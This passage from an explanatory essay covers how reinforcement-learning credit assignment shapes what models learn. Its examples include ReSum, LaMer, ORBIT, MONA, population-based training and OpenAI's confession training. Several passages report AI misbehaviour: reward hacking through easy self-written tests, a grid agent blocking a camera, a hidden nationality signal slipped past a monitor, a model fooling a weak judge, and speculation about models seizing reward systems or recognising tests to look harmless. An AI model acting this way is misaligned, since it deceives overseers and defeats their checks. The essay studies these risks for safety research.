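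Momentum can also carry the policy past the clipping limit. When a token's gradient becomes zero, the running average still contains earlier gradients that point in the same direction. Fontana and colleagues calculate that, with typical settings, the first step after the gradient vanishes is still about 92% as large as the last step before it. Their formula gives about 85% for the second step. The calculation assumes that the whole reward gradient vanishes at once, but in a real batch many tokens would still be inside their limits. The policy can therefore keep drifting past the limit until the software collects new rollouts.

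Since momentum combines gradients from different updates, it might seem to connect an action with rewards from later rollouts. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the running average after update t is

$$m_t=(1-\beta_1)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\beta_1^{\,t-k}\,g_k$$

where g_k is the gradient from update k and β₁ is typically 0.9. Each g_k already contains its own rewards multiplied by the gradients of its own actions. Momentum reuses these products in later updates, but it never multiplies a reward from update 8 by the gradient of an action from update 7.

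In the daily dilemma with one-day rollouts, every g_k has expected value −dp/dθ, so any weighted average of them still favors defection.

Later rewards have one indirect effect on what remains of an earlier gradient, because they change AdamW's divisor. Large later gradients shrink the earlier gradient's remaining push on a weight, whether the later results were good or bad. The divisor can't reverse the sign of that push, so it doesn't give an action credit for a good result in a later rollout.

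### Seeking return on one action

In the essay for Redwood Research, Mallen argues that uneven credit could affect which goals a model learns. A return-on-the-action seeker seeks only the credit for its current action. When there is one undiscounted reward at the end of the episode, it behaves just like a reward-on-the-episode seeker, so training gives no behavioral reason to prefer either.

When actions in the same rollout receive different credit, training can favor a return-on-the-action seeker over a model that seeks the highest total reward. Reward changes the model only through the return credited to each action, so when that return diverges from total reward, a model that pursues the return does better by the measure training uses. In the MONA loan experiment, the rewriting step received only the monitor's score. A model that wanted the highest total reward might accept a lower score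 for the rewrite to pass on the applicant's nationality and improve the later decision. Training would discourage that choice, which a return-on-the-action seeker would have no reason to make.

Different returns do not always create such a conflict. Exponentially discounting rewards that arrive at several points gives each action a different return, but Mallen notes that no step loses return by leaving later choices to the next. Dividing by length changes how much a short success is worth compared with a long one, but it doesn't separate the two motives, because every token in a rollout gets the same divisor. GiGPO gives actions in the same rollout different credit, so it could in principle favor the narrower motive.

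Mallen also suggests that clipping advantages or gradients separately for each action could make the actions' incentives differ slightly. In a footnote, he adds that once an action reaches the clipping limit, a higher return brings no further reinforcement, so a model that gambles on extremely high returns gets less reinforcement than its average return would suggest. He says training might instead favor an *influence-seeker*, which wants to keep its influence over the AI's behavior even if that means less reward, or a model that still wants return but cares little about very large amounts.

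A return-on-the-action seeker might be less dangerous than a reward-on-the-episode seeker, because a takeover would be nearly impossible with a single action. But the model could still cooperate across several actions. If some of them gained control of the reward system, it could reward the earlier actions that had helped while giving up almost nothing, so Mallen is not very reassured by the difficulty of cooperation. He also thinks return-on-the-action seeking is somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token, because computation per token is limited.

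Mallen's argument is theoretical. He describes these motives as idealized and expects real models to have mixtures of them. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a later post on the same family of motives, he calls the analysis speculation and says much of it might be wrong.

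## Experiments with small learners that crossed the episode boundary

Although the policy gradient gives an action no credit for reward in a later rollout, other parts of a training process can still favor actions that increase later reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this with very small learners on a version of the daily dilemma. They used several algorithms, all set to ignore future reward, and some of the learners still cooperated.

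### A dilemma against one's past self

In this version, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Its reward depends on what it did one step ago and what it does now.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the next step's reward. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. The agent observes nothing before it acts, and a coin toss sets its "previous action" for the first step. Its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting.

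The discount factor γ is 0, so an action's return is only the reward on the same step. An algorithm passes the test if the agent learns to defect, and fails if the agent cooperates more often than it defects. Cooperation counts as failure, even though it brings more reward over time, because the dilemma stands in for cases where developers don't want a system to improve its own future circumstances. For example, a news recommender can make its predictions more accurate by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

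Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behavior would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The incentive to cooperate is present in every run of the dilemma, since cooperation raises total reward, but whether it is revealed depends on the algorithm. A learner that is too small, undertrained or unlucky may fail to act on a revealed incentive, so the researchers made the task simple enough that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive revealed to it.

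### Copying the best learners

Plain REINFORCE passed the test because its agents almost never learned to cooperate. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it scores the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes their learning rates. Each learner still used REINFORCE with γ = 0, and its score was only the reward on the last step of the interval.

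With this outer loop, the agents often cooperated, especially in large populations (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and with short intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and a short interval gives the software more chances to copy that learner before gradient updates make it less cooperative.

A test without reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A learner had to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other on the next step. With ordinary training, the learner predicted zero, while population-based training with many learners often produced learners that predicted more than 0.5, which increased their error on the current step but made the next step easier to predict.

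### A longer horizon or a correlation with the past

One explanation is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than their own updates cover. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop, which adjusted the policy to increase the total reward over the last T steps. Agents then cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

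The arithmetic is the same as for joining several days into one rollout. Over T steps, each cooperation costs 1/2, and every gift except the last arrives in time to count, so the outer loop's push towards cooperation is

$$(T-1)\cdot 1-\frac{T}{2}=\frac{T}{2}-1$$

This is −1/2 for one step, 0 for two and +4 for ten. The formula leaves out the inner loop, which pushes towards defection on every step.

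A longer horizon cannot explain why population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the software was exploiting a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to have a gift waiting. If a learner cooperates with a steady probability p, its expected reward on any single step is

$$p-\frac{p}{2}-\frac12=\frac{p-1}{2}$$

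The first term is the benefit inherited from the learner's past, and the second is the reward lost by cooperating now. The learner's own gradient holds the first term fixed, so it includes only the second. A comparison between learners includes both, because each learner inherits from its own past. Selection therefore approximately follows the total derivative, and one reward per learner is enough for this.

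In the paper's example, five learners with no inner loop all cooperate until one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the software copies it over a second learner. On the next step, the new defector earns 1/2 because its environment still holds a gift, but the original defector has used up its own gift and earns −1/2. The software therefore copies the new defector over the original. The payoffs imply that defection then disappears, although Krueger and colleagues write that the cycle repeats. On the following step, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, so the software starts copying cooperators over defectors. Within a few steps, all five cooperate again.

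### Why Q-learning sometimes cooperated

To isolate the correlation, the researchers used *Q-learning* without any outer loop. With γ = 0, Q-learning keeps a running average of each action's reward. The agent took the action with the higher average, except when it explored at random, at a rate of 10%. In three of the five runs the paper presents first, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. In the full set, 10 of 30 agents mostly cooperated, and some still did so in runs of 50,000 steps.

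The researchers gave each of these agents an invented memory of defecting and earning −1/2, and made sure that each started with a gift. Without this help, the agents always learned to defect. Q-learning can therefore sustain cooperation in this dilemma, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that cooperation would often arise unaided.

In the cooperating runs, the running averages for both actions stayed near −0.07. Cooperating earns 0 after a cooperation and −1 after a defection, so an average of −0.07 means that about 93% of cooperations followed another cooperation. Defecting earns +1/2 after a cooperation and −1/2 after a defection, so the same average means that only about 43% of defections followed a cooperation. This 50-percentage-point difference is worth 1/2 in reward, which exactly cancels the immediate advantage of defecting.

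These figures also determine c, the share of steps on which the agent cooperates. The agent switches from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so 0.07c = 0.43(1 − c). This gives c = 0.86, which is within the range in the experiments.

The agent gets there by alternating between cooperating and defecting. During a cooperative stretch, an exploratory defection earns +1/2 and raises the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the agent starts to defect regularly, but each defection after the first earns −1/2. The average for defecting then falls, and the agent returns to cooperating.

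If the agent had a fixed policy with independent choices, its previous action would not predict its current one, and defecting would earn 1/2 more on average. The correlation appears because the running averages combine rewards from periods when the agent had different policies. REINFORCE, by contrast, uses rewards from the current policy and then discards them. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that a learner that repeats whatever has gone well ends up following evidential decision theory, which judges a choice by the results that usually accompany it, including those it did not cause.

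Theory suggests that this kind of cooperation depends on continued exploration. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies learners of this type when rewards depend directly on the policy. One of its examples is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize alone. The payoffs in this example are those in Krueger and colleagues' dilemma multiplied by ten, plus ten, but they depend on a prediction of the policy instead of on the previous action.

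Bell and colleagues proved that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one in which every action is the best available to an agent that follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every action, but less and less often, and that its estimates become accurate. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both prizes, which corresponds to always defecting. They also proved that, as exploration fades, an agent can keep choosing each of two actions a lasting share of the time only if always taking one would earn the same as always taking the other. Always cooperating earns more than always defecting, so this would rule out a permanent 86% mixture. The results do not transfer exactly to the dilemma, because a learner that has just switched to defecting can still benefit from its last cooperation. Bell and colleagues left policy gradients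 to future work.

### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. The software keeps as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then leaves its gift to whichever learner comes next. If the learner before it cooperates with probability q, its expected reward is

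$$q-\frac{p}{2}-\frac12$$

The learner's cooperation now only lowers its own score. It also raises a competitor's score, which further reduces the learner's chance of being among the best 20%.

With swapping, no Q-learning agent mostly cooperated, and the undesired behavior fell to nearly its level under ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. The method assumes that the copies of the environment do not affect one another. It works best with more learners than there are steps in the interval, so that no learner returns to an environment before the software next compares scores.

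Swapping failed in a more realistic setting, a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender learned to predict which article a reader would click. Readers became more interested in whatever topic it put at the top of the page, and the types of reader that liked its suggestions came back more often. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by learning the readers' tastes, or by changing those tastes and the mix of readers.

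The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without copying the most accurate ones every ten steps. Copying made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership faster and shifted readers' interests further. Greater accuracy does not fully explain this, because among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained with copying caused more change at the same level of accuracy. Below 60%, they caused less. The simulation's rules guarantee some change, so the experiment can show only that copying increases it.

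Context swapping made no significant difference to these shifts, and without the outer loop it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues had considered it unsuitable for this experiment because the simulated readerships drift apart, so the best recommendations in one copy may be poor in another. By contrast, all copies of the dilemma have the same payoffs and differ only in whether a gift is waiting.

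### Choosing among language-model runs

An outer loop like this now exists for language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained eight learners at a time on puzzles, mathematics and personal-assistant tasks such as managing email and calendars. Each learner used an ordinary critic-free method. Every few updates, the software scored each learner on held-out validation tasks and replaced the weights of any that had fallen far enough behind with those of a stronger learner. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues note that population-based training has seen little use in this field.

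Copying weights greatly improved results on a set of logic puzzles when training began with badly chosen settings. Eight independent learners averaged 40.9% at the end of training. Copying alone raised this to 70.1%, and copying combined with random changes to the settings raised it to 76.4%. Much of the gain came from rescuing runs that would otherwise have collapsed. This shows that selection can strongly influence which weights survive, even when all the learning within each run comes from gradients.

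Xu and colleagues did not test whether selection encourages a model to give up reward now for reward later, and their set-up gives a model little opportunity to do so. In one set of assistant tasks, for example, validation and training use different simulated users' data, so a helpful file left behind in training cannot raise a validation score. A learner can still affect its later score through its own weights. It might try unusual methods that often fail in training but teach it something useful, and selection would favor that kind of exploration.

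The results on the dilemma suggest how a less careful comparison could go wrong, although this is an inference that no one has shown in a language model. Suppose a company lets eight versions of a coding agent each maintain their own repository for a month, and keeps the version that does best on the last ticket. An agent that writes notes for later tickets loses a little time on every ticket, including the last, but it starts the last ticket with a month of its own notes. The selection can therefore favor an agent for what it did on earlier tickets, even though only the last one is scored. Shuffling the repositories among the agents before the last ticket, as in context swapping, would remove the note-writer's advantage, and so would starting each agent in an identical fresh repository.

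Carlsmith describes a similar case, which he calls unrealistic. In it, developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the final game. If agents could sacrifice earlier games to improve their last one, this selection would favor those that did. But he adds that, depending on the details, outer loops like this may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. He also thinks the selection pressure from researchers trying several algorithms and keeping the best is weak enough to ignore when estimating the chance of scheming.

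Picking one of eight finished runs is a single choice that conveys at most three bits of information. In Xu and colleagues' puzzle runs, the software typically validated a learner every 0.4 hours for 66 hours, so it had roughly 165 opportunities to replace that learner's weights. A developer who relies on short episodes has more reason to check for shared state when selection is this frequent.

### Learning from older policies' rollouts

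Language-model training rarely uses Q-learning, but it sometimes combines data from different policies. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most methods still collect fresh rollouts, use them for a few updates and discard them. But waiting for the slowest rollout leaves expensive hardware idle. Asynchronous training avoids this wait, and *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard way to scale up. *DORA* (2026) explains that a batch in asynchronous GRPO can mix rollouts from several versions of the policy, up to a maximum age. Other methods store rollouts for reuse, although *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) warns that language models change so quickly during training that even recent rollouts can be badly out of date.

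Mixing policy versions in a batch could recreate the correlation that kept Q-learning agents cooperating. No experiment appears to have tested this in a language model, but the policy gradient shows how it could happen. In the daily dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 and raises the reward of the next day's agent by 10. Suppose the current policy cooperates half the time, and half of the batch comes from an older version that cooperated 90% of the time. Each version received reward from its own cooperation on earlier days, averaging 9 for the older version and 5 for the current one. The baseline is the mean reward of the whole batch, 6.3.

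If the software treats every rollout as if the current policy had produced it, the expected gradient is

$$\tfrac12\big[(9-6.3)\times 1.6-1.8\big]\frac{dp}{d\theta}+\tfrac12\big[-1\big]\frac{dp}{d\theta}=+0.76\,\frac{dp}{d\theta}$$

The number 1.6 is the average gradient of the current policy's log-probabilities over the older version's actions. If the current policy had chosen those actions, this average would be zero and the inherited gifts would cancel. But the older rollouts contain frequent cooperation and high rewards, so training favors cooperation even though every rollout lasts one day. Without any gifts, the same calculation gives −0.84.

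The usual correction multiplies each rollout's contribution by ρ, the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Clipping limits this ratio. A full correction restores the expected gradient to −1, but clipping can undo this. With limits of 20%, clipping removes the updates that would move the policy further from the older version and keeps those that would bring it back. The gradient for this batch is then about +1.0, which is further from the correct value than with no correction.

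This example exaggerates the difference between versions, and a limit on rollout age would normally keep it smaller. A group baseline also avoids the problem if all rollouts in the group start from the same state, because the benefit they inherit then cancels out. The risk is greatest when the baseline covers the whole batch, the environment persists between rollouts, and old data stay in use for a long time. *COPC* (2026) reports that its method still improves training with rollouts 64 steps old.

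A critic can also preserve the effects of an earlier policy. Zhao and colleagues found that the lag in asynchronous training biases the critic towards the older policy. If training bootstraps from such a critic, the bias can affect how much credit an action gets for the state it leads to.

### No published test on a language model

Nobody appears to have published a test of a language model on Krueger and colleagues' dilemma. One of the paper's authors proposed such a test in a forum post, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*. The author considered describing the goal in a prompt, but warned that the result would be hard to interpret and might depend on the wording. They preferred fine-tuning the model on the dilemma with a reinforcement learning method that ignores future reward. If the model still cooperated, the author would consider this fairly strong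 evidence that it was malign and would advise against deploying it.

That interpretation would first require ruling out ordinary causes. A language model's training data includes many examples of people cooperating in prisoner's dilemmas, and the model may begin by imitating them. A commenter on the post raised this problem, and the author suggested testing on material far from the training data, perhaps in an invented language. Imitation should fade as training continues, because the gradient favors defection. If cooperation persists, the training software could still be causing it, through stale rollouts, a critic that carries value across steps, or selecting checkpoints by reward.

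A capable model might also recognize the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data, and defect to look harmless. The author therefore suggests more complex environments built on the same principle. Defection in the simple version would show that the training method can teach a model to defect, but not that the model had no interest in later steps.

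## Language-model training that joins or divides tasks

Several teams have changed how much of a model's work each reward applies to in language-model training and measured what the models learned. Some apply one reward across several context windows or several attempts at a task, mainly to make agents more capable. Others avoid applying a later reward to earlier work, so that the model has less incentive to cheat.

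### One search across several context windows

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSum*, trained agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. One example question gives a few facts about a painter's family and marriages and asks for the title of a literary work based on the painter. The agents could hold only 32,000 tokens in context, and their failed searches often ran past that limit. ReSum therefore has a separate model summarize the search when the context is nearly full. The agent then continues with only the question and the summary.

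For training, the software cuts each search at its summaries. A search with two summaries becomes three pieces, which the paper calls "training episodes". Only the last piece contains an answer, which a judge model scores as 1 or 0. The software compares the scores of whole searches on the same question, as in ordinary GRPO, and gives every piece the advantage of the search it came from.

If two of eight searches succeed, each successful search has an advantage of +1.73. A query the agent typed in the first context gets the same advantage as the answer it gave two contexts later. If each piece were its own incentivized episode, the first two pieces would receive no reward, because neither contains an answer. The engineers' episode is one piece, but the incentivized episode lasts from an action until the judge scores the final answer.

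Unlike AutoCompact's, this training can't improve the wording of the summaries, because it doesn't change the separate model that writes them. The agent's earlier searches receive credit because they supplied the material for a useful summary. The training loss averages over pieces, so a search split into three pieces gets three times the weight of one that fits in a single context.

The researchers trained agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and tested them on three sets of difficult search tasks. The abstract reports that summaries alone improved results by 4.5% and that training added a further 8.2%. The results tables show a smaller gain from training, with success on a single try averaging 4.4 percentage points higher across the three agents and three test sets than for untrained agents using the same summaries. The largest gain was on a set of Chinese-language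 questions, where the 7-billion-parameter agent improved from 17.2% to 27.1%.

Sharing the reward explains only part of this. Wu and colleagues also trained agents with ordinary GRPO, without summaries, and then gave them summaries at test time. The agents trained with ReSum scored an average of 2.4 points higher than these. Besides sharing credit across summaries, ReSum training included longer searches and practice at continuing from a summary. To isolate the effect of sharing the reward, one would have to compare ReSum with training that cuts the searches in the same places but rewards each piece separately.

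### Three attempts at the same puzzle

Reward can also carry over between attempts at the same task. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give an agent up to three attempts at a puzzle, each starting from the same position. After a failure, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt begins with the earlier attempts and reflections in its context. The sequence ends when the agent succeeds. In the paper's terms, each attempt is an episode and the whole sequence is a trial.

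The method, LaMer, is a form of *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains a model to learn from experience within a task while its weights stay fixed. Its return for an action at step t of attempt n is

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

Here g_t^(n) is the usual return from the rest of the current attempt, and g_0^(m) is the full return from a later attempt m. The maximum number of attempts, N, is three, and the discount between attempts, γ_traj, is 0.6. A reward in the next attempt counts for 60% of its value, and a reward in the one after that for 36%. If γ_traj were 0, each attempt would be its own incentivized episode.

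In the daily dilemma, this return would give the agent −1 + 0.6 × 10, or +5, for cooperating on the first of three days. In LaMer's puzzles, however, the environment resets between attempts, so only information carries over from one attempt to the next.

Suppose a success is worth 1, and ignore any discounting within an attempt. If the agent fails first and succeeds second, the actions in its first attempt get 0.6 credit. If it succeeds immediately, they get 1. An agent that already knows the solution therefore loses 0.4 of credit by failing on purpose.

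An agent that doesn't know the solution may benefit from exploring. Suppose it has two attempts. A guess succeeds half the time, and the agent learns nothing from it. Exploring lowers its chance of success on the first attempt to 40%, but if that attempt fails, the second succeeds 90% of the time.

| Strategy | Success on first attempt | Success on second attempt, after a failure | Credit if each attempt stands alone | Credit across both attempts |
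|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Explore | 40% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Fail on purpose, then succeed | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.60 |

The fourth column gives the expected credit for the first attempt. Ordinary training favors guessing, while LaMer favors exploring. Failing on purpose receives less credit than guessing or exploring, even if it guarantees success on the second attempt. Giving up the first attempt would be worthwhile only if the agent had little chance of succeeding anyway, and in that case using the attempt to gather information is sensible.

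Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Sokoban (a game about pushing boxes onto targets), MineSweeper and Webshop (a simulated online shop). They compared LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary method they tried. For each puzzle, LaMer used eight trials of up to three attempts, and GiGPO used 24 separate attempts.

| Task | GiGPO, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | GiGPO, within three attempts | LaMer, within three attempts |
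|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

In the results table, LaMer gains about 19 points on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. The abstract swaps these two figures, listing the gains on the three tasks as 11, 14 and 19 points.

LaMer's agent did worse on the first attempt, by about 8 points on MineSweeper and 6 on Webshop. Training on a return that includes later attempts can lead an agent to give up reward on the first attempt for more reward later. A reward-on-the-episode seeker would behave this way too, though someone who took a single attempt to be the episode might mistake the behavior for a sign of a beyond-episode goal.

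Some of the improvement comes from the reflections. With only the records of earlier attempts and no reflections, success within three attempts on Sokoban fell to 34.8%, below GiGPO's 44.1%, though success on MineSweeper and Webshop stayed well above GiGPO's. Keeping only the reflections worked better than keeping both, with 80.5% on MineSweeper and 92.8% on Webshop. Training also reinforces the reflections, using the reward from the next attempt.

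Varying the discount tests the span more directly, because it changes how much later attempts count but leaves the attempts and reflections in place. A discount of 0.6 gave the best success within three attempts on Sokoban and Webshop, while MineSweeper did better with 0.9. Counting later attempts more heavily therefore did not always help, even though the measure was success on any of the three attempts.

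Jiang and colleagues also trained agents on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld and tested them on two other kinds. On one, agents succeeded 81.0% of the time with LaMer and 58.1% with ordinary training. On the other, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%. Training with LaMer took about twice as long because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another.

### Learning habits that transfer to new games

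Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, used a simpler version of the same idea, called ORBIT. The agent plays a game three times and keeps the whole record in its context. Its reward is the number of games it wins, with no discount, and GRPO gives every token in all three games the same advantage. The pass@k rewards described earlier differ in that the attempts are usually independent and a second success adds nothing to the reward.

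An agent that loses one game while learning the rules and then wins two gets a reward of 2. An agent that wins each game half the time and never improves averages 1.5. Deliberately losing a game gives up one point, which lowers the total reward unless the information gained adds more than a point in later games. If the record of all three games exceeds 32,000 tokens, the software cuts it off and sets the entire reward to zero, so a long first game can wipe out the reward for winning the next two.

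Lin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested it on two unfamiliar games, maze navigation and Mastermind. They trained a comparison model on the same five games but rewarded it for a single attempt.

| Model | Maze, third attempt | Mastermind, third attempt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
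| Reward for one attempt | 45% | 21% |
| Reward across three attempts | 55% | 59% |

Training on single attempts made the model's third attempt at Mastermind worse than before training, while training across attempts more than doubled its success. The model trained across attempts had therefore learned something more general than how to play the five training games.

The researchers also counted how many new states the model visited in its second attempt after failing the first. The average was 4.7 for ORBIT, 4.1 for training on single attempts and 1.6 for the original model. ORBIT's lead over single-attempt training is small, so better use of earlier information may matter more than extra exploration. As with ReSum, the comparison changes two things at once, because the ORBIT model both practiced reading its own earlier games and received credit for making them informative.

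Larger models gained most on the third attempt. First-attempt success sometimes fell for the 14-billion-parameter model, much as it did with LaMer. Neither method gives credit on the last attempt for information that might help with another one, so the incentive to explore for later attempts ends there, just as the incentive to cooperate ends on the last day of a joined rollout.

### Short spans as preparation for long ones

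A model can benefit from training on a short span before a long one. The Minecraft agent of He and colleagues first earned reward for individual actions and later for completing whole tasks. It could act through basic mouse and keyboard commands or higher-level instructions, and the first stage taught it when to use each.

By the end of that stage, the model relied too heavily on particular kinds of action, which limited exploration on long tasks. The researchers used the model's choices to relabel their data, trained the base model on the relabelled data, and then rewarded it for whole tasks. Across more than 800 tasks, the resulting agent succeeded 54.6% of the time on average, compared with 41.6% for a version that skipped the single-action stage. Both versions finished with whole-task rewards, so the result supports adding the earlier stage but doesn't show which span is better on its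 own.

### Separating the reward for tests from the reward for code

Joining tasks can teach an agent to prepare for later work, but the agent may also prepare to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with two-step programming problems. The model first writes ten tests and gets a score for whether they are valid and correct. It then writes code and gets a score for passing its own tests.

One of the problems is to write a function that checks whether a triangle is isosceles. A model could write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles. A function that always returns "true" would pass all ten.

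Let q be the score for the tests and c the score for the code. The test score has a weight of 0.1. Leaving out discounting, the credit for writing the tests is

$$\text{ordinary reinforcement learning: } 0.1q+c \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } 0.1q$$

Suppose varied tests lead to code that passes 60% of them, while easy tests lead to code that passes them all. Both sets of tests are correct, so q is 1 for both. Ordinary training gives the varied tests a credit of 0.7 and the easy tests a credit of 1.1. MONA gives each set 0.1.

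MONA removes the reward for making the tests easy, but it doesn't reward making them varied. Their variety depends on other influences, such as habits the model already had. In ten runs of each method, these influences were enough. Code from ordinary training scored higher than MONA's on the model's own tests, but it did badly on separate, high-quality tests, where MONA's code scored higher. Both methods used the same scores, and the researchers confirmed that under both methods the model tried making the tests easy.

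The starting model could already solve most of these problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. They think this changed how it explored, in ways that are hard to pin down. The experiment also used a critic, a network that estimates future reward. A critic-free method could make the same separation by computing one advantage for the tests and another for the code. If it added the scores together before comparing siblings, the reward for the code would again count toward the tests.

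A sign error in one run of the loan experiment gives further evidence that the later reward matters. The researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning the applicant's nationality. With ordinary training, the model still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality. The monitor's penalty can't explain the hidden signal in that run, but the reward for the loan decision can.

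MONA cannot prevent a cheat that fits into one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that looks up the expected answers to its tests. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step the largest unit they can evaluate accurately.

### Choosing how many steps share reward

Developers can also choose a span between a single step and the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a small simulated grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The camera ends the run when it detects a box entering the hole, so the intended solution earns a little less than 1. If the agent first uses a box to block the camera, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn almost 2.

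The researchers trained agents to look different numbers of steps ahead. With accurate approval from an overseer, an agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in one box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to cheat by blocking the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons failed to do the task, and a somewhat longer horizon fixed this. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon long enough for the agent to learn the task but too short for it to learn the cheat. They found it by running the agents and checking their behavior, so developers who can't recognize the cheat would have a harder time choosing a horizon.

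A fixed horizon cuts off later rewards completely, while a discount only reduces them. But if the horizon covers several steps, rewards beyond it can still influence an earlier step indirectly, because they shape how the policy acts on later steps, and those actions affect the rewards that the earlier step receives. The researchers expect this influence to be milder than that of training directly on the later rewards, but they find it hard to predict.

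A longer horizon doesn't always produce more reward. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes a path that earns −91.

Even when a longer span makes a strategy profitable, training may not find it. In an experiment reported in an appendix, two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each model valued the item more than its rival did in half of the auctions. When each auction had its own reward, the models learned to bid up to their limits, as expected. When the reward covered the whole series, the researchers expected them to take turns winning at very low prices.

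The models tried to cooperate, some by announcing their limits and some by hiding information about them in their opening bids. Their rewards rose when they did this, but they always returned to competitive bidding. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the learning set-up, which had long episodes and updates from several agents. Lengthening the incentivized episode did not change the models' final behavior.

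Even with a shorter span, the overseer needs a way to approve individual steps. In the loan task, the overseer might use a prediction market to estimate how useful each rewritten application will be. Traders could notice the hidden signal, correctly predict that it would lead to a high score, and raise their estimates. The overseer would then reward the signal without understanding it, even though no loan decision had been made. A forecast can therefore bring back the incentive to cheat if the forecaster understands the cheat and the overseer doesn't.

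MONA agents also can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize as good. The researchers give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first thought was a mistake. Because of this limitation, they did not recommend using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring was enough.

### Rewarding a confession separately

A single transcript can contain two incentivized episodes. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to answer a request and then, when asked, report whether it had followed its instructions. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer.

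To see why the separation matters, suppose a model has cheated on a programming task and earned a reward of 1. The judge accepts a false denial half the time and an honest confession 90% of the time. Suppose first that developers take away the answer's reward whenever the model confesses, and credit the report with the total reward.

| Arrangement | Credit for denying | Credit for confessing |
|---|---:|---:|
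| Confessing cancels the answer's reward, and the report gets the total | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| The report has its own reward | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The first arrangement teaches the model to deny cheating, while the second teaches it to confess. If the answer also got credit for the report, training could favor answers that are easy to report on, whether or not they are good.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the report to an anonymous tip line where the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep the reward it got by cheating. The argument doesn't assume that the judge is hard to fool. In the paper's example, a model given a difficult programming task has a 10% chance of passing honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. Lying in the report might also be rewarded half the time, but showing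 exactly how it cheated could be rewarded more often.

OpenAI tested this by training both the answer and the report with the same weak judge. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write the required number in brackets after each sentence, even when the count was wrong, and the judge often accepted it. During training, the judge became worse at detecting bad answers, while the reports became more accurate. By the end, the model reported almost every failure.

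This task suits confessions well because the judge can check a sentence once the model has pointed to it. The model may not detect other kinds of mistakes, or may have no simple proof of them. OpenAI found that most missing confessions came from real confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake.

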